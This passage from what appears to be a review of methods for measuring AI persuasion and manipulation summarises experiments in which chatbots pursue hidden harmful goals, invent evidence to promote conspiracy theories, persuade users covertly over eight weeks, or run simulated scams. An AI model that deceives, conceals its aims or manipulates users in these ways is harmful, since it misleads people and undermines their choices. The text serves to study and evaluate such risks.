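The same limit applies to a smaller trial. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden harmful goal, or an assistant with the same kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics. In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone and 41.5% with the added tactics. In financial decisions, the rate was 59.6% with the added tactics and slightly higher with the hidden goal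 alone. The tactics had no detectable effect on these rates, but with only about 40 people per arm in each domain, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The assistant with the hidden goal alone was also free to use the same tactics.

### Why cues and outcomes within conversations mislead

Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between particular cues and outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. No cue was significantly linked to actions.

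The researchers randomized the prompt, but the model's cues depended on what each person wrote, so it doesn't follow that fear appeals backfire. Suppose that fear appeals have no effect, that the model uses them mostly with people who resist its first arguments, and that half of 1,000 people are resistant.

| | Minds changed with fear appeals | Minds changed without fear appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant people | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
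| Receptive people | 70 of 100 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Everyone | 130 of 400 (33%) | 320 of 600 (53%) |

Fear appears to lower the success rate by 20 points, though it had no effect on anyone. Even if it had raised everyone's chance of changing their mind by 10 points, fear would still appear to make the chatbot less persuasive in the overall comparison.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain that randomly assigning people to a prompt identifies the effect of that assignment. But the chatbot and the person produce the conversation together, so its features reflect who the person is. They imagine a chatbot instructed to be rude. A therapist using it soon calms the exchange down, while an internet troll escalates it, and the two probably held different attitudes before they started. Zhang (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational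 Tendencies*, found the same difficulty in text conversations with counsellors. A link between a counsellor's behaviour and the result may reflect the other person's emotional state and openness, or the time of the shift.

This also limits what evaluators can learn from automated manipulation detectors. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with a chatbot that had a hidden incentive in some conditions. They scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier detection frameworks. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. This is good evidence that detector scores can't replace measurements of belief change, but weaker evidence that manipulative techniques don't work, because a model that uses them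 mainly on resistant people could produce a correlation near zero. The main analysis also ignored the direction of movement, so it counted people who moved away from the chatbot's position the same as people who moved toward it.

To measure the effect of one cue, an evaluator can randomize it inside the conversation. At a chosen point, the system prepares two replies with the same facts, one with the cue and one without, and sends one at random. Comparing the two groups of participants gives the effect of using the cue at that point, including its effect on the rest of the conversation. Measuring each of eight cues this way takes many more participants than comparing prompts.

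### Deception

False claims are easier to identify than pressure or exploitation, because a fact-checker can compare them with the evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used fact-checking in four experiments with 3,996 US adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. They allowed the chatbot to make up evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

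The table shows the average change in belief and, when the chatbot was promoting the theory, the share of its supporting claims that the fact-checker rated false.

| Experiment and model | Change after promotion | Change after debunking | False claims in promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: standard GPT-4o with an accuracy rule | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
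| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. When instructed to raise belief in the theories, it mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people assigned to talk to it.

These figures are changes from before the conversation to after it, because the experiments had no group without persuasion. Costello and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work in which people who talked to an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs. The experiments randomly assigned people to promotion or debunking, and in the first experiment the two groups ended up about 26 points apart. That gap doesn't depend on the assumption that beliefs would have hardly changed without persuasion, but dividing it into a rise of 13.6 and a fall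 of 12.1 does.

The accuracy rule cut the effect of promotion by more than half, while debunking worked almost as well as before. However, Costello and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to the rule, and they did not preregister the experiment. They recruited the third sample separately, and its participants were on average 11 years younger than those in the second. Differences between the samples could therefore explain some of the change, but probably not most of it, because a sample that was simply harder to persuade should also have responded less to debunking. In addition, age was not reliably related to susceptibility.

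Removing lies explains only part of the smaller effect. In about 15% of promotion conversations under the accuracy rule, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Since the overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%, roughly two thirds of the effect without the rule. So a model that kept mostly to accurate claims could still move people towards a theory that was probably false.

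A chatbot could mislead people with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the first three experiments, promoting the theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The fourth experiment, which randomized people between models, provides similar evidence. Gemini 3 Pro made false claims more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but raised belief less, though it also more often failed to argue for the theory. Counting false statements gives useful evidence of process harm, but it won't detect a chatbot that misleads people with true ones.

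Participants' impressions were not a reliable guide. In the first two experiments, they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's and judged the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Across all four experiments, participants rated the debunking chatbot slightly higher in conversations where the model followed its instructions.

### Concealment

Many definitions of manipulation require a hidden aim, and an experiment can vary what people know about the aim without altering the chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. One group received no disclosure, another saw a label stating that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions. The survey platform displayed the disclosures,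 so the chatbot had no access to them and could not adapt to them.

Opinions moved by 12.6 points without disclosure and 13.1 with the AI label. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Full disclosure, which revealed the AI's goal and instructions, cut the effect roughly in half, to 6.3 points.

This comparison is about as clean as the subject allows, but it doesn't show that half of the chatbot's influence was manipulation. The chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, and people who learn that someone wants to persuade them may discount sound arguments along with bad ones. The informed participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which is itself a reason for distrust. On the other hand, all participants knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the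 policy, so the experiment may understate the effect of complete concealment.

People who saw the full disclosure also rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, although the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. Such ratings evidently depend on what people know about a chatbot as well as on how it behaves.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, disclosed technique as well as purpose. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the objective. Because the interface named the tactics, explained them and revealed the incentive together, the trial shows that the combination protects people but not which part is responsible.

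An evaluator could separate resistance to manipulation from resistance to persuasion in general by varying both whether the chatbot is honest or manipulative and whether participants are told its goal. Half of the participants would talk to an honest chatbot and half to a manipulative one, and half of each group would be told the chatbot's goal. If disclosure reduced both chatbots' persuasive effect equally, the evaluator would have found a general suspicion of persuaders. A larger drop for the manipulative chatbot would suggest that its technique depended on people not knowing the goal.

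Telling people about a chatbot's aim is different from instructing the chatbot to hide it. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, that instruction made the chatbot more subtle, and it sold fewer sponsored books. An evaluator who compares an "open" prompt with a "concealing" prompt therefore changes both what the chatbot writes and what people know.

### Regret after disclosure

Another test is whether people stand by a belief or choice once they learn how the chatbot influenced them. People who do may have had their own reasons for it, but if they change their minds, the influence may have depended on their not knowing about it.

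Costello and colleagues told everyone in the promotion groups that the AI might have used false information, then gave them a second conversation in which another model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, which shows that the correction did more than cancel the false claims. Because the correction was also a persuasive conversation, the 19.2-point drop combines regret at having been misled with the effect of new arguments.

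The fourth experiment gave the same kind of correction to people in both the promotion and debunking groups. The correction reversed the effects of promotion and left those of debunking in place, which is what one would want from a test of manipulation. But the correcting model was told to look for false claims, and it would have found far fewer of them after most debunking conversations. The procedure would be less likely to catch a chatbot that had relied on guilt, or on true but selective facts.

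People can also regret a choice without having been manipulated. Some book buyers gave up their choice when they learned of a hidden sponsor, even though the chatbot had only described the books neutrally. A lack of regret is weak evidence that no manipulation occurred, because a manipulated belief may persist after the disclosure.

A better version would tell people the chatbot's technique and goal, without arguing the issue again, after both honest and manipulative conversations. Researchers can't ethically withhold this explanation from anyone they have deceived, but they can randomize its timing. Half the participants would give their final answer just before the explanation and half just after it. The difference between the two groups' answers would be the effect of disclosure, and the evaluator could check whether that effect was larger after manipulation than after honest argument.

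## Choosing what to measure: beliefs, actions and persistence

The choice of outcome measure can change a conclusion as much as the choice of control. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, the manipulative model's uplift over the cards was more than twice as large for flipped beliefs as for petition signatures.

### Proxies and final outcomes

Advertisers want purchases, but purchases are rare and can come weeks after an advertisement. So they often judge a campaign by clicks, or by whether people remember the brand or say they intend to buy. These are proxies, outcomes that are easier to measure and stand in for the one that matters. Proxies can make a campaign look more effective than it is. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues analysed, the median lift was nearly six times as large for early steps such as viewing a page as for final steps such as buying.

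Persuasion research relies heavily on proxies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 12 comparisons of language models with human persuaders. Ten measured attitudes, one measured intentions, and only one measured behaviour, which was choosing an answer in a quiz. Two of the ten attitude measures were ratings of how effective a message seemed, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate its real influence.

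The petition example shows when an attitude can stand in for an action. Suppose 40% of people who favour the petition sign it, as do 5% of everyone else, and a conversation raises the share in favour from 30% to 50%. If the conversation affects signing only by changing opinions, and new supporters sign as readily as old ones, signing rises by

20% × (40% − 5%) = 7 percentage points.

Either assumption can fail. New supporters may be weakly committed, and if only 10% of them sign, signatures rise by 1 point. Or the conversation may change nobody's opinion but push existing supporters to act. If it doubled their signing rate to 80%, signatures would rise by 12 points while the proxy stayed the same.

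An evaluator who only wants to rank chatbots can use opinion change as a proxy if the chatbots that change opinions most also produce the most signatures, even if it doesn't predict the number of signatures. Checking whether the rankings match takes an experiment that measures both outcomes under many conditions.

### The petition and donation experiments

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes two such experiments. The researchers paid 14,779 UK adults to take part and collected 17,950 responses. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. About a fifth of participants, the control group, chatted with a model about a neutral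 topic such as recycling or antibiotics. The rest talked for an average of about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim.

Signing took some effort. Participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. Anyone who stopped partway counted as not having signed.

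Study 1, in September 2025, combined five models with three kinds of prompt: facts about the petition, facts about the organisation, or one of 200 randomly chosen persuasion prompts. Study 2, in March 2026, used four models and compared eight strategies, including factual argument, emotional appeals, help with planning when and how to act, and a combined strategy that let the model choose among the others. The table gives the uplift over the neutral chat.

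| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | 11.3 points | 6.1 points |
| Share of own study bonus donated | 4.9 points (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for the organisation | 2.3 clicks, out of a possible 100 | not measured |

The effect on signing is large and appears in two separate samples. The evidence for an effect on clicking is weaker, because the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

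The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points does not show how much the new strategies added, because the models, some of the petitions and the participants also changed. Both studies included the prompt that supplied facts about the petition, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16, so more than half of the increase appeared with the same strategy.

### What a correlation across conditions can show

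In Study 2, support for the petition also rose by 0.15 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), and support for the organisation rose by 0.18. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in Study 1, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 (0 means that one effect doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly). Across the eight strategies in Study 2, the correlation was 0.18.

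Thousands of people took part, but the correlations are calculated from only 15 and 8 data points. The 95% interval is roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18. Pooling the two studies only narrows the range to about −0.4 to 0.5. These results make a near-perfect relationship very unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The effects being correlated are also estimates. Study 1 had about 430 people in each combination, so chance could scatter the signing effects by about 2 points. If the true effects differed by less than that, the correlation would have been weak however closely attitudes and signing were related. Noise was less of a problem in Study 2, where a rough calculation from the test of differences between strategies suggests that about two thirds of the variation in signing effects was real. The attitude effects can't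 have been mostly noise, because they had a correlation of 0.85 with how much participants said they had learned. Noise would have weakened a strong correlation in Study 2, but probably not hidden it.

A direct comparison of prompts is more convincing. In Study 1, supplying facts about the petition raised support for it by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for the random prompts, yet signing rose by about the same amount under both (12 and 13 points). In Study 2, the same factual prompt was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16 points, against an average of 20 for the other strategies. Attitude change was therefore a poor guide to which prompt was most likely to make people act.

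Beliefs may still affect actions despite these results. A correlation across conditions doesn't measure how the two are related within individuals, and the people whose support rose most may well have been the most likely to sign. All the conditions also involved capable models that were trying to persuade. Including some very poor persuaders would probably have produced a strong correlation, since they would have done badly on both outcomes. The mismatch may be partly because signing rose most among people who already supported the petition, as in the example where a conversation pushes existing supporters to act.

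Belief measures can also overstate an effect on behaviour. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots promote conspiracy theories, participants' belief rose substantially, but the mock social media posts they wrote afterwards hardly changed. When the chatbots debunked the theories instead, both beliefs and posts changed.

### Choosing a scale

An evaluator can report how far people moved on a scale or how many crossed a threshold. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports both for attitudes to a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Some participants had one openly persuasive conversation, while others spent eight weeks using an assistant instructed to slip in arguments when the subject came up naturally.

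| Measure | One open conversation | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| The same index, on its five-point scale | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The last row is the easiest to interpret but the least precise. The covert effect is about 1.9 standard errors from zero on the index but only 0.8 on the yes/no measure. The yes/no measure loses precision because it uses one question instead of three and because it ignores everyone whose answer shifted without crossing the cutoff.

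The number of people who cross a threshold also depends on where they start. If a conversation moves everyone up by 5 points on a 0–100 scale, only those who began less than 5 points below the midpoint switch sides. That might be 2% of people on a polarised issue and 20% on an unfamiliar one. It is usually best to use the continuous scale as the main outcome for beliefs and to reserve yes/no outcomes for real decisions, such as signing. If a threshold is necessary, the evaluator should fix it before collecting data.

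The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because both *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* use "percentage points" for movement on a 0–100 scale. In both papers, an effect of 10 points means that the average answer moved by 10, not that one person in ten changed sides.

Attitude scales also have a maximum, so someone who already gives a petition 7 out of 7 cannot register any further increase, however persuasive the conversation. This ceiling effect can make a chatbot look weak among people who already support the petition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial score was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers note that part of this gap may reflect a ceiling effect. One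 precaution is to choose issues with moderate initial support, as the *Levers* team did in its first experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether ceiling effects could explain why attitudes and petition signing changed in different people, and concluded that they could not.

### Answers that please the experimenter

Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want (a demand effect). If this adds 2 points to both groups' scores, it cancels out of the uplift. But the effect is likely to be larger in the treated group, because participants can guess the expected answer from a persuasive chatbot's arguments.

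Evidence from ordinary survey experiments is reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 respondents and found that telling a random subset the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to confirm the hypothesis made no detectable difference on average, although it did in some cases. But they point out that people in such surveys usually see only one version of the material and have to work out what the researchers are comparing. A chatbot that argues openly for one side makes the expected answer much easier to guess.

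Evaluators can measure the problem directly with a method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018). They tell some participants that the researchers expect high answers and others that the researchers expect low ones. Suppose average support for a policy, out of 100, is as follows.

| | Told to expect low answers | Told nothing | Told to expect high answers |
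|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 57 | 60 | 62 |
| Neutral chat | 48 | 50 | 51 |

The ordinary estimate is 60 − 50 = 10 points. Allowing for demand effects, the smallest estimate is 57 − 51 = 6 points and the largest is 62 − 48 = 14. If participants' own guesses affect their answers no more than these hints do, the true effect lies between 6 and 14 points.

Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, stronger cues moved answers by about 0.6. Support for the petitions rose by 0.15 in Study 2, and attitudes to basic income moved by 0.36 after one open conversation. Demand effects could therefore account for a good part of a small attitude effect, but only unusually strong pressure to please could explain the larger one. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review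 the evidence and conclude that the impact is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

Measuring real actions only partly solves the problem. Giving a campaign group one's name and email address is a bigger commitment than moving a slider, but a paid participant may still treat signing as part of the job.

### When more people drop out of one group

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people who dislike arguing with a chatbot may leave before the final question. Dropout after assignment was low in the large trials, at 4.0% and 2.9% in the petition experiments and between 1.7% and 5.0% in the *Levers* and expert-persuader studies. Dropout differed between conditions in parts of the *Levers* and expert-persuader studies, so the researchers had to check whether this could explain their results.

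*Levers* made the same check as Sehgal and colleagues, and its main results held when it assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. This check does not account for the possibility that the conversation reduced their support for the policy.

The expert-persuader study used Lee bounds, which allow for the worst case when one group loses more people than the other. Suppose 97% of the treated group and 95% of the control group finish. Then about 2% of the treated finishers (2 in 97) would have left if they had been in the control group, but the evaluator can't tell which ones. If 30% of treated finishers sign, removing all of these people from the signers lowers the rate to 28.5%, while removing them all from the non-signers instead raises it to 30.6%. If 10% of control finishers sign, the effect is between 18.5 and 20.6 points. The method assumes that the treatment makes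 nobody more likely to leave. In the expert-persuader study, the AI's advantage over humans was positive throughout the study's own range.

### How long effects last

To test persistence, researchers contact participants again after weeks or months and repeat the questions. They have to contact the control group too, because the news also changes opinions. They should also recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who return. Otherwise, a change in who answers could make the effect appear to fade.

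People who are asked the same question twice may try to match their earlier answer. Mummolo and Peterson mention a study of political framing that avoided this by asking a key question only in its final survey. An evaluator could ask a randomly chosen group of participants nothing straight after the conversation, but would then not know how far their views shifted at first.

The table shows what recent follow-ups found. In their side study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view.

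| Trial | Time since conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 standard deviations | 60% |
| *Levers*, GPT-4o | 1 month | not given for returners | not given | 36% to 42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

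The shares of the original effects that survived are uncertain. In the longest follow-up, the AI's later effect has an interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so between 3% and 26% of its original effect may have survived. The human persuaders' later effect was not distinguishable from zero.

This comparison involves different trials and models, but it suggests that effects fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. An evaluator therefore can't measure at one month and extrapolate at a constant rate. If only about 40% of the remaining effect lasted each month, about 1% would be left after five months.

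Persistence is also some evidence against demand effects. The paper with the longest follow-up argues that participants who were only trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to keep it up for months. That is a good reason to think some of the change was real, but it does little to explain the 11 points that disappeared. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, heard counterarguments later or only been polite at first.

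The same team tested whether an effect on giving lasted. About four and a half months after conversations about Save the Children, participants received a new £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision.

Persistence is also harder to measure in trials of manipulation, because researchers must correct the false beliefs of anyone they have deceived, and after that they can't see how long those beliefs would have lasted. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, and acknowledge that they can't tell a lasting change from temporary compliance. Researchers could instead study persistence with honest persuasion and assume that manipulated beliefs fade at a similar rate, but nobody has established that they do.

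All these follow-ups came after one conversation or a few short ones, whereas people may return to a chatbot every day. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset comes from a study closer to such repeated use. Participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, over four weeks with one of four randomly assigned models, and answered questions about persuasion after each session. Because the models were randomly assigned, researchers can compare their influence over time. To estimate the uplift from talking to a model at all, a trial would also need a control group that had no such conversations during those weeks.

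How much persistence matters depends on the harm. A belief about a candidate has to last until polling day to change a vote, but a fraud can succeed even if the victim believes it for only a few minutes.

### Signatures as stand-ins for harmful actions

Developers who worry about manipulation usually have serious harms in mind, such as people handing over their savings, refusing a vaccine or cutting off their family. Participants can't give informed consent to a deception they don't know about, and an explanation afterwards may correct a false belief but won't bring back lost savings. Trials therefore use small, mostly harmless actions, such as signing a petition for better treatment of pigs, and these too are proxies for the harms that concern developers.

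Signing a petition demands less of people than such actions do. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the outcomes they measured as relatively undemanding and call for research on higher-stakes behaviour, such as vaccination. In Study 1, the conversations had a large effect on whether people left charity money with the petition's organisation, which cost them nothing, and a small effect on how much tedious clicking they would do for it. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that effects shrink as actions become more demanding.

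Much of the effect on signing also came from supporters who already approved of the action, whereas a harmful action usually goes against the person's own interests. For both reasons, an uplift of 20 points in signatures probably overstates how often a similar conversation could talk people into serious harm. However, a real fraudster could spend weeks on a victim and would face none of the limits that an ethics board places on a trial.

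Simulation can bring the measured action closer to the harmful one. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to follow its request. Researchers can record the decision to comply and stop before anyone loses anything. However, the request has to be believable, and people who know they are in a study may assume they won't be harmed.

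An evaluator who has to use stand-ins for serious decisions can offer several actions that require increasing sacrifice, such as giving an email address, giving up part of a bonus and giving up all of it, and report how the uplift changes from one to the next. If the uplift falls steeply, there is little reason to expect the largest effect to carry over to serious decisions. If it hardly falls, there is more reason for concern, though this is still an extrapolation.

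Even a real signature given during a paid study is a proxy for what people do elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on trials, but election results and sales have so many causes that a modest effect would be hard to detect in them without a control group.

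## Measuring persuasion in ordinary use

Advertisers deal with this problem by putting the control group inside the service that people already use. Evaluators could do the same with a chatbot, but they could no longer guarantee that participants have a persuasive conversation, as they can in a paid trial. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may never raise a subject it could argue about. A paid trial therefore measures the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often one occurs in ordinary use.

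### Comparing everyone, exposed or not

In the basic design, called a holdout, an advertiser withholds an advertisement from a random part of the audience, then compares purchases between the two groups. The treated group includes people who never saw the advertisement, so the difference is the effect of being assigned to treatment, known as the intent-to-treat effect. Dropping the unexposed people from only the treated group would reintroduce selection bias.

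Counting everyone, including users who never see the argument, makes its effect harder to detect. Suppose a company randomly splits 200,000 users of its assistant into two equal groups. In one group, the assistant argues for the planning petition whenever local planning comes up, which happens with 5% of users.

| | Users per group | Sign if treated | Sign if not | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss planning | 5,000 | 14% | 12% | 2 points |
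| Never discuss planning | 95,000 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.1 points |

Comparing the whole groups gives an uplift of 0.1 points with a margin of error of about 0.18, so the company couldn't rule out zero. The people who never discussed planning dilute the effect to a twentieth of its size, and their signatures add random variation. Comparing only the 5,000 people in each group who discussed planning would give an estimate of 2 points with a margin of about 1.3.

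The 0.1 is still the right figure for the instruction's total influence (100 extra signatures per 100,000 users), but it is hard to measure. Dilution can be worse in online advertising than in this example. Johnson and colleagues note that if everyone online during the campaign is eligible for a trial, 3% or fewer of the people in it may see the advertisement.

### Logging what the control group would have seen

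Ghost ads log when a control user would have seen the withheld advertisement, so an analyst can remove the unexposed people from both groups. But a website can reject an advertisement that the platform sends, for example because it blocks that advertiser. The platform finds out about rejections only for advertisements it actually sends, so the log for control users would include some that websites would have rejected.

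Johnson and colleagues therefore built a version for Google called predicted ghost ads, which makes the same prediction for both groups:

1. The platform randomly assigns each user to treatment or control.
2. When a space comes up, the platform runs a simulated auction that includes the advertisement, whichever group the user is in.
3. If the advertisement wins, the platform logs a predicted exposure.
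4. The platform then runs the real auction, leaving the advertisement out for control users.
5. The analyst compares all the users with a logged prediction in one group with all those in the other, and counts only what they do after their first one.

Johnson and colleagues warn against comparing treated users who actually saw the advertisement with control users who had a logged prediction that they would have seen it, because errors in the prediction would then affect only the control group.

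One test of the method used a retargeting campaign, in which a sports retailer advertised to people who had recently looked at its products. Over two weeks, 566,377 users had at least one predicted exposure. The advertisements raised visits to the retailer's site by 17% and purchases by 11%, and the campaign cost only $30,500. Comparing everyone in the two groups, including people with no predicted exposure, gave estimates with 6 to 16 times the variance, so a trial relying on that comparison would have needed roughly ten times as many people.

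Only the first predicted exposure is strictly comparable between the groups. Once people have seen an advertisement, they may behave differently, and the platform responds by showing it to them more or less often. The same would happen with a chatbot, because its first persuasive reply can change what the user writes afterwards.

### Dividing by the difference in exposure

An analyst without a ghost log can still estimate the effect on the people who were exposed:

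complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ difference in exposure between the groups.

In the petition example, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2 points. Compliers are people who are exposed if assigned to treatment and not exposed otherwise. The assignment can change only their outcomes, so if they make up 5% of the group and move by 2 points on average, the whole group moves by 0.1 points. Dividing by 0.05 also increases the margin of error from 0.18 to 3.6 points, so it does not recover the precision lost to dilution.

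The formula requires random assignment and two further assumptions. The exclusion restriction means that assignment affects people only through exposure, as the analyst has defined it. Suppose the instruction also made the assistant slightly warmer about the petition's organisers in conversations that the analyst didn't count as exposure. The formula would then attribute the effect of those conversations to the ones that were counted. Monotonicity means that assignment to treatment never prevents exposure. It would fail if the instructed assistant was so irritating that some users stopped discussing planning and missed arguments that the ordinary version would have given them.

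### Eight weeks of covert argument

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues applied these methods to a chatbot. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and voice, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

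- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the assistant had instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, briefly, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted naturally.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** these people used the same assistant as the control group, then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

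The researchers compared the covert group with the other two groups combined, before the open conversation took place. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36.

The covert effect passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. On the yes/no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the interval runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.7. The best estimate is small, but the experiment does not rule out a shift that could decide a close election.

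The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic topics to the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group. It did so in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

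Most other political subjects would have provided fewer opportunities for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

### Why the covert effect was so small

A mention of basic income was not always an argument, because the assistant sometimes hedged. For the complier effect, Velez and colleagues counted as exposed only people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, assignment to covert persuasion raised this share by 51 percentage points. The division is

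0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067,

which the researchers give as 0.068 from unrounded figures, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. If the hedged mentions also moved people a little, this is an overestimate.

The complier effect is about a fifth of what it would be if lack of exposure were the whole explanation, which is close to 0.36. People who never encountered the argument therefore account for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion, and the argument's smaller effect on those who did encounter it accounts for a factor of about five.

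Part of that second factor is probably that the persuasive effect fades over time. People answered the survey questions right after the open conversation, but possibly several weeks after a covert argument. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, and among them the complier effect was 0.14. The researchers did not randomize who was in this group, so the figure is only suggestive.

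Covert arguments were also shorter, which left less room for information. The assistant's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint of the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it supplies and how fast. After coaching, experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages.

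Weak models are a less likely explanation, because in a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a single paid conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Some users noticed the covert persuasion. Users exposed to it rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did on a five-point scale of how much it tried to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues think this commercial cost would discourage a company from manipulating its users. The evidence for that is modest, because trust in the assistant and the number of messages people sent did not measurably change.

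### Replaying conversations

Velez and colleagues also predicted how often each participant would encounter persuasion. They took participants' conversations from the four weeks before treatment, reran the opening turns with the persuasive instruction added, and recorded how often the assistant argued about basic income.
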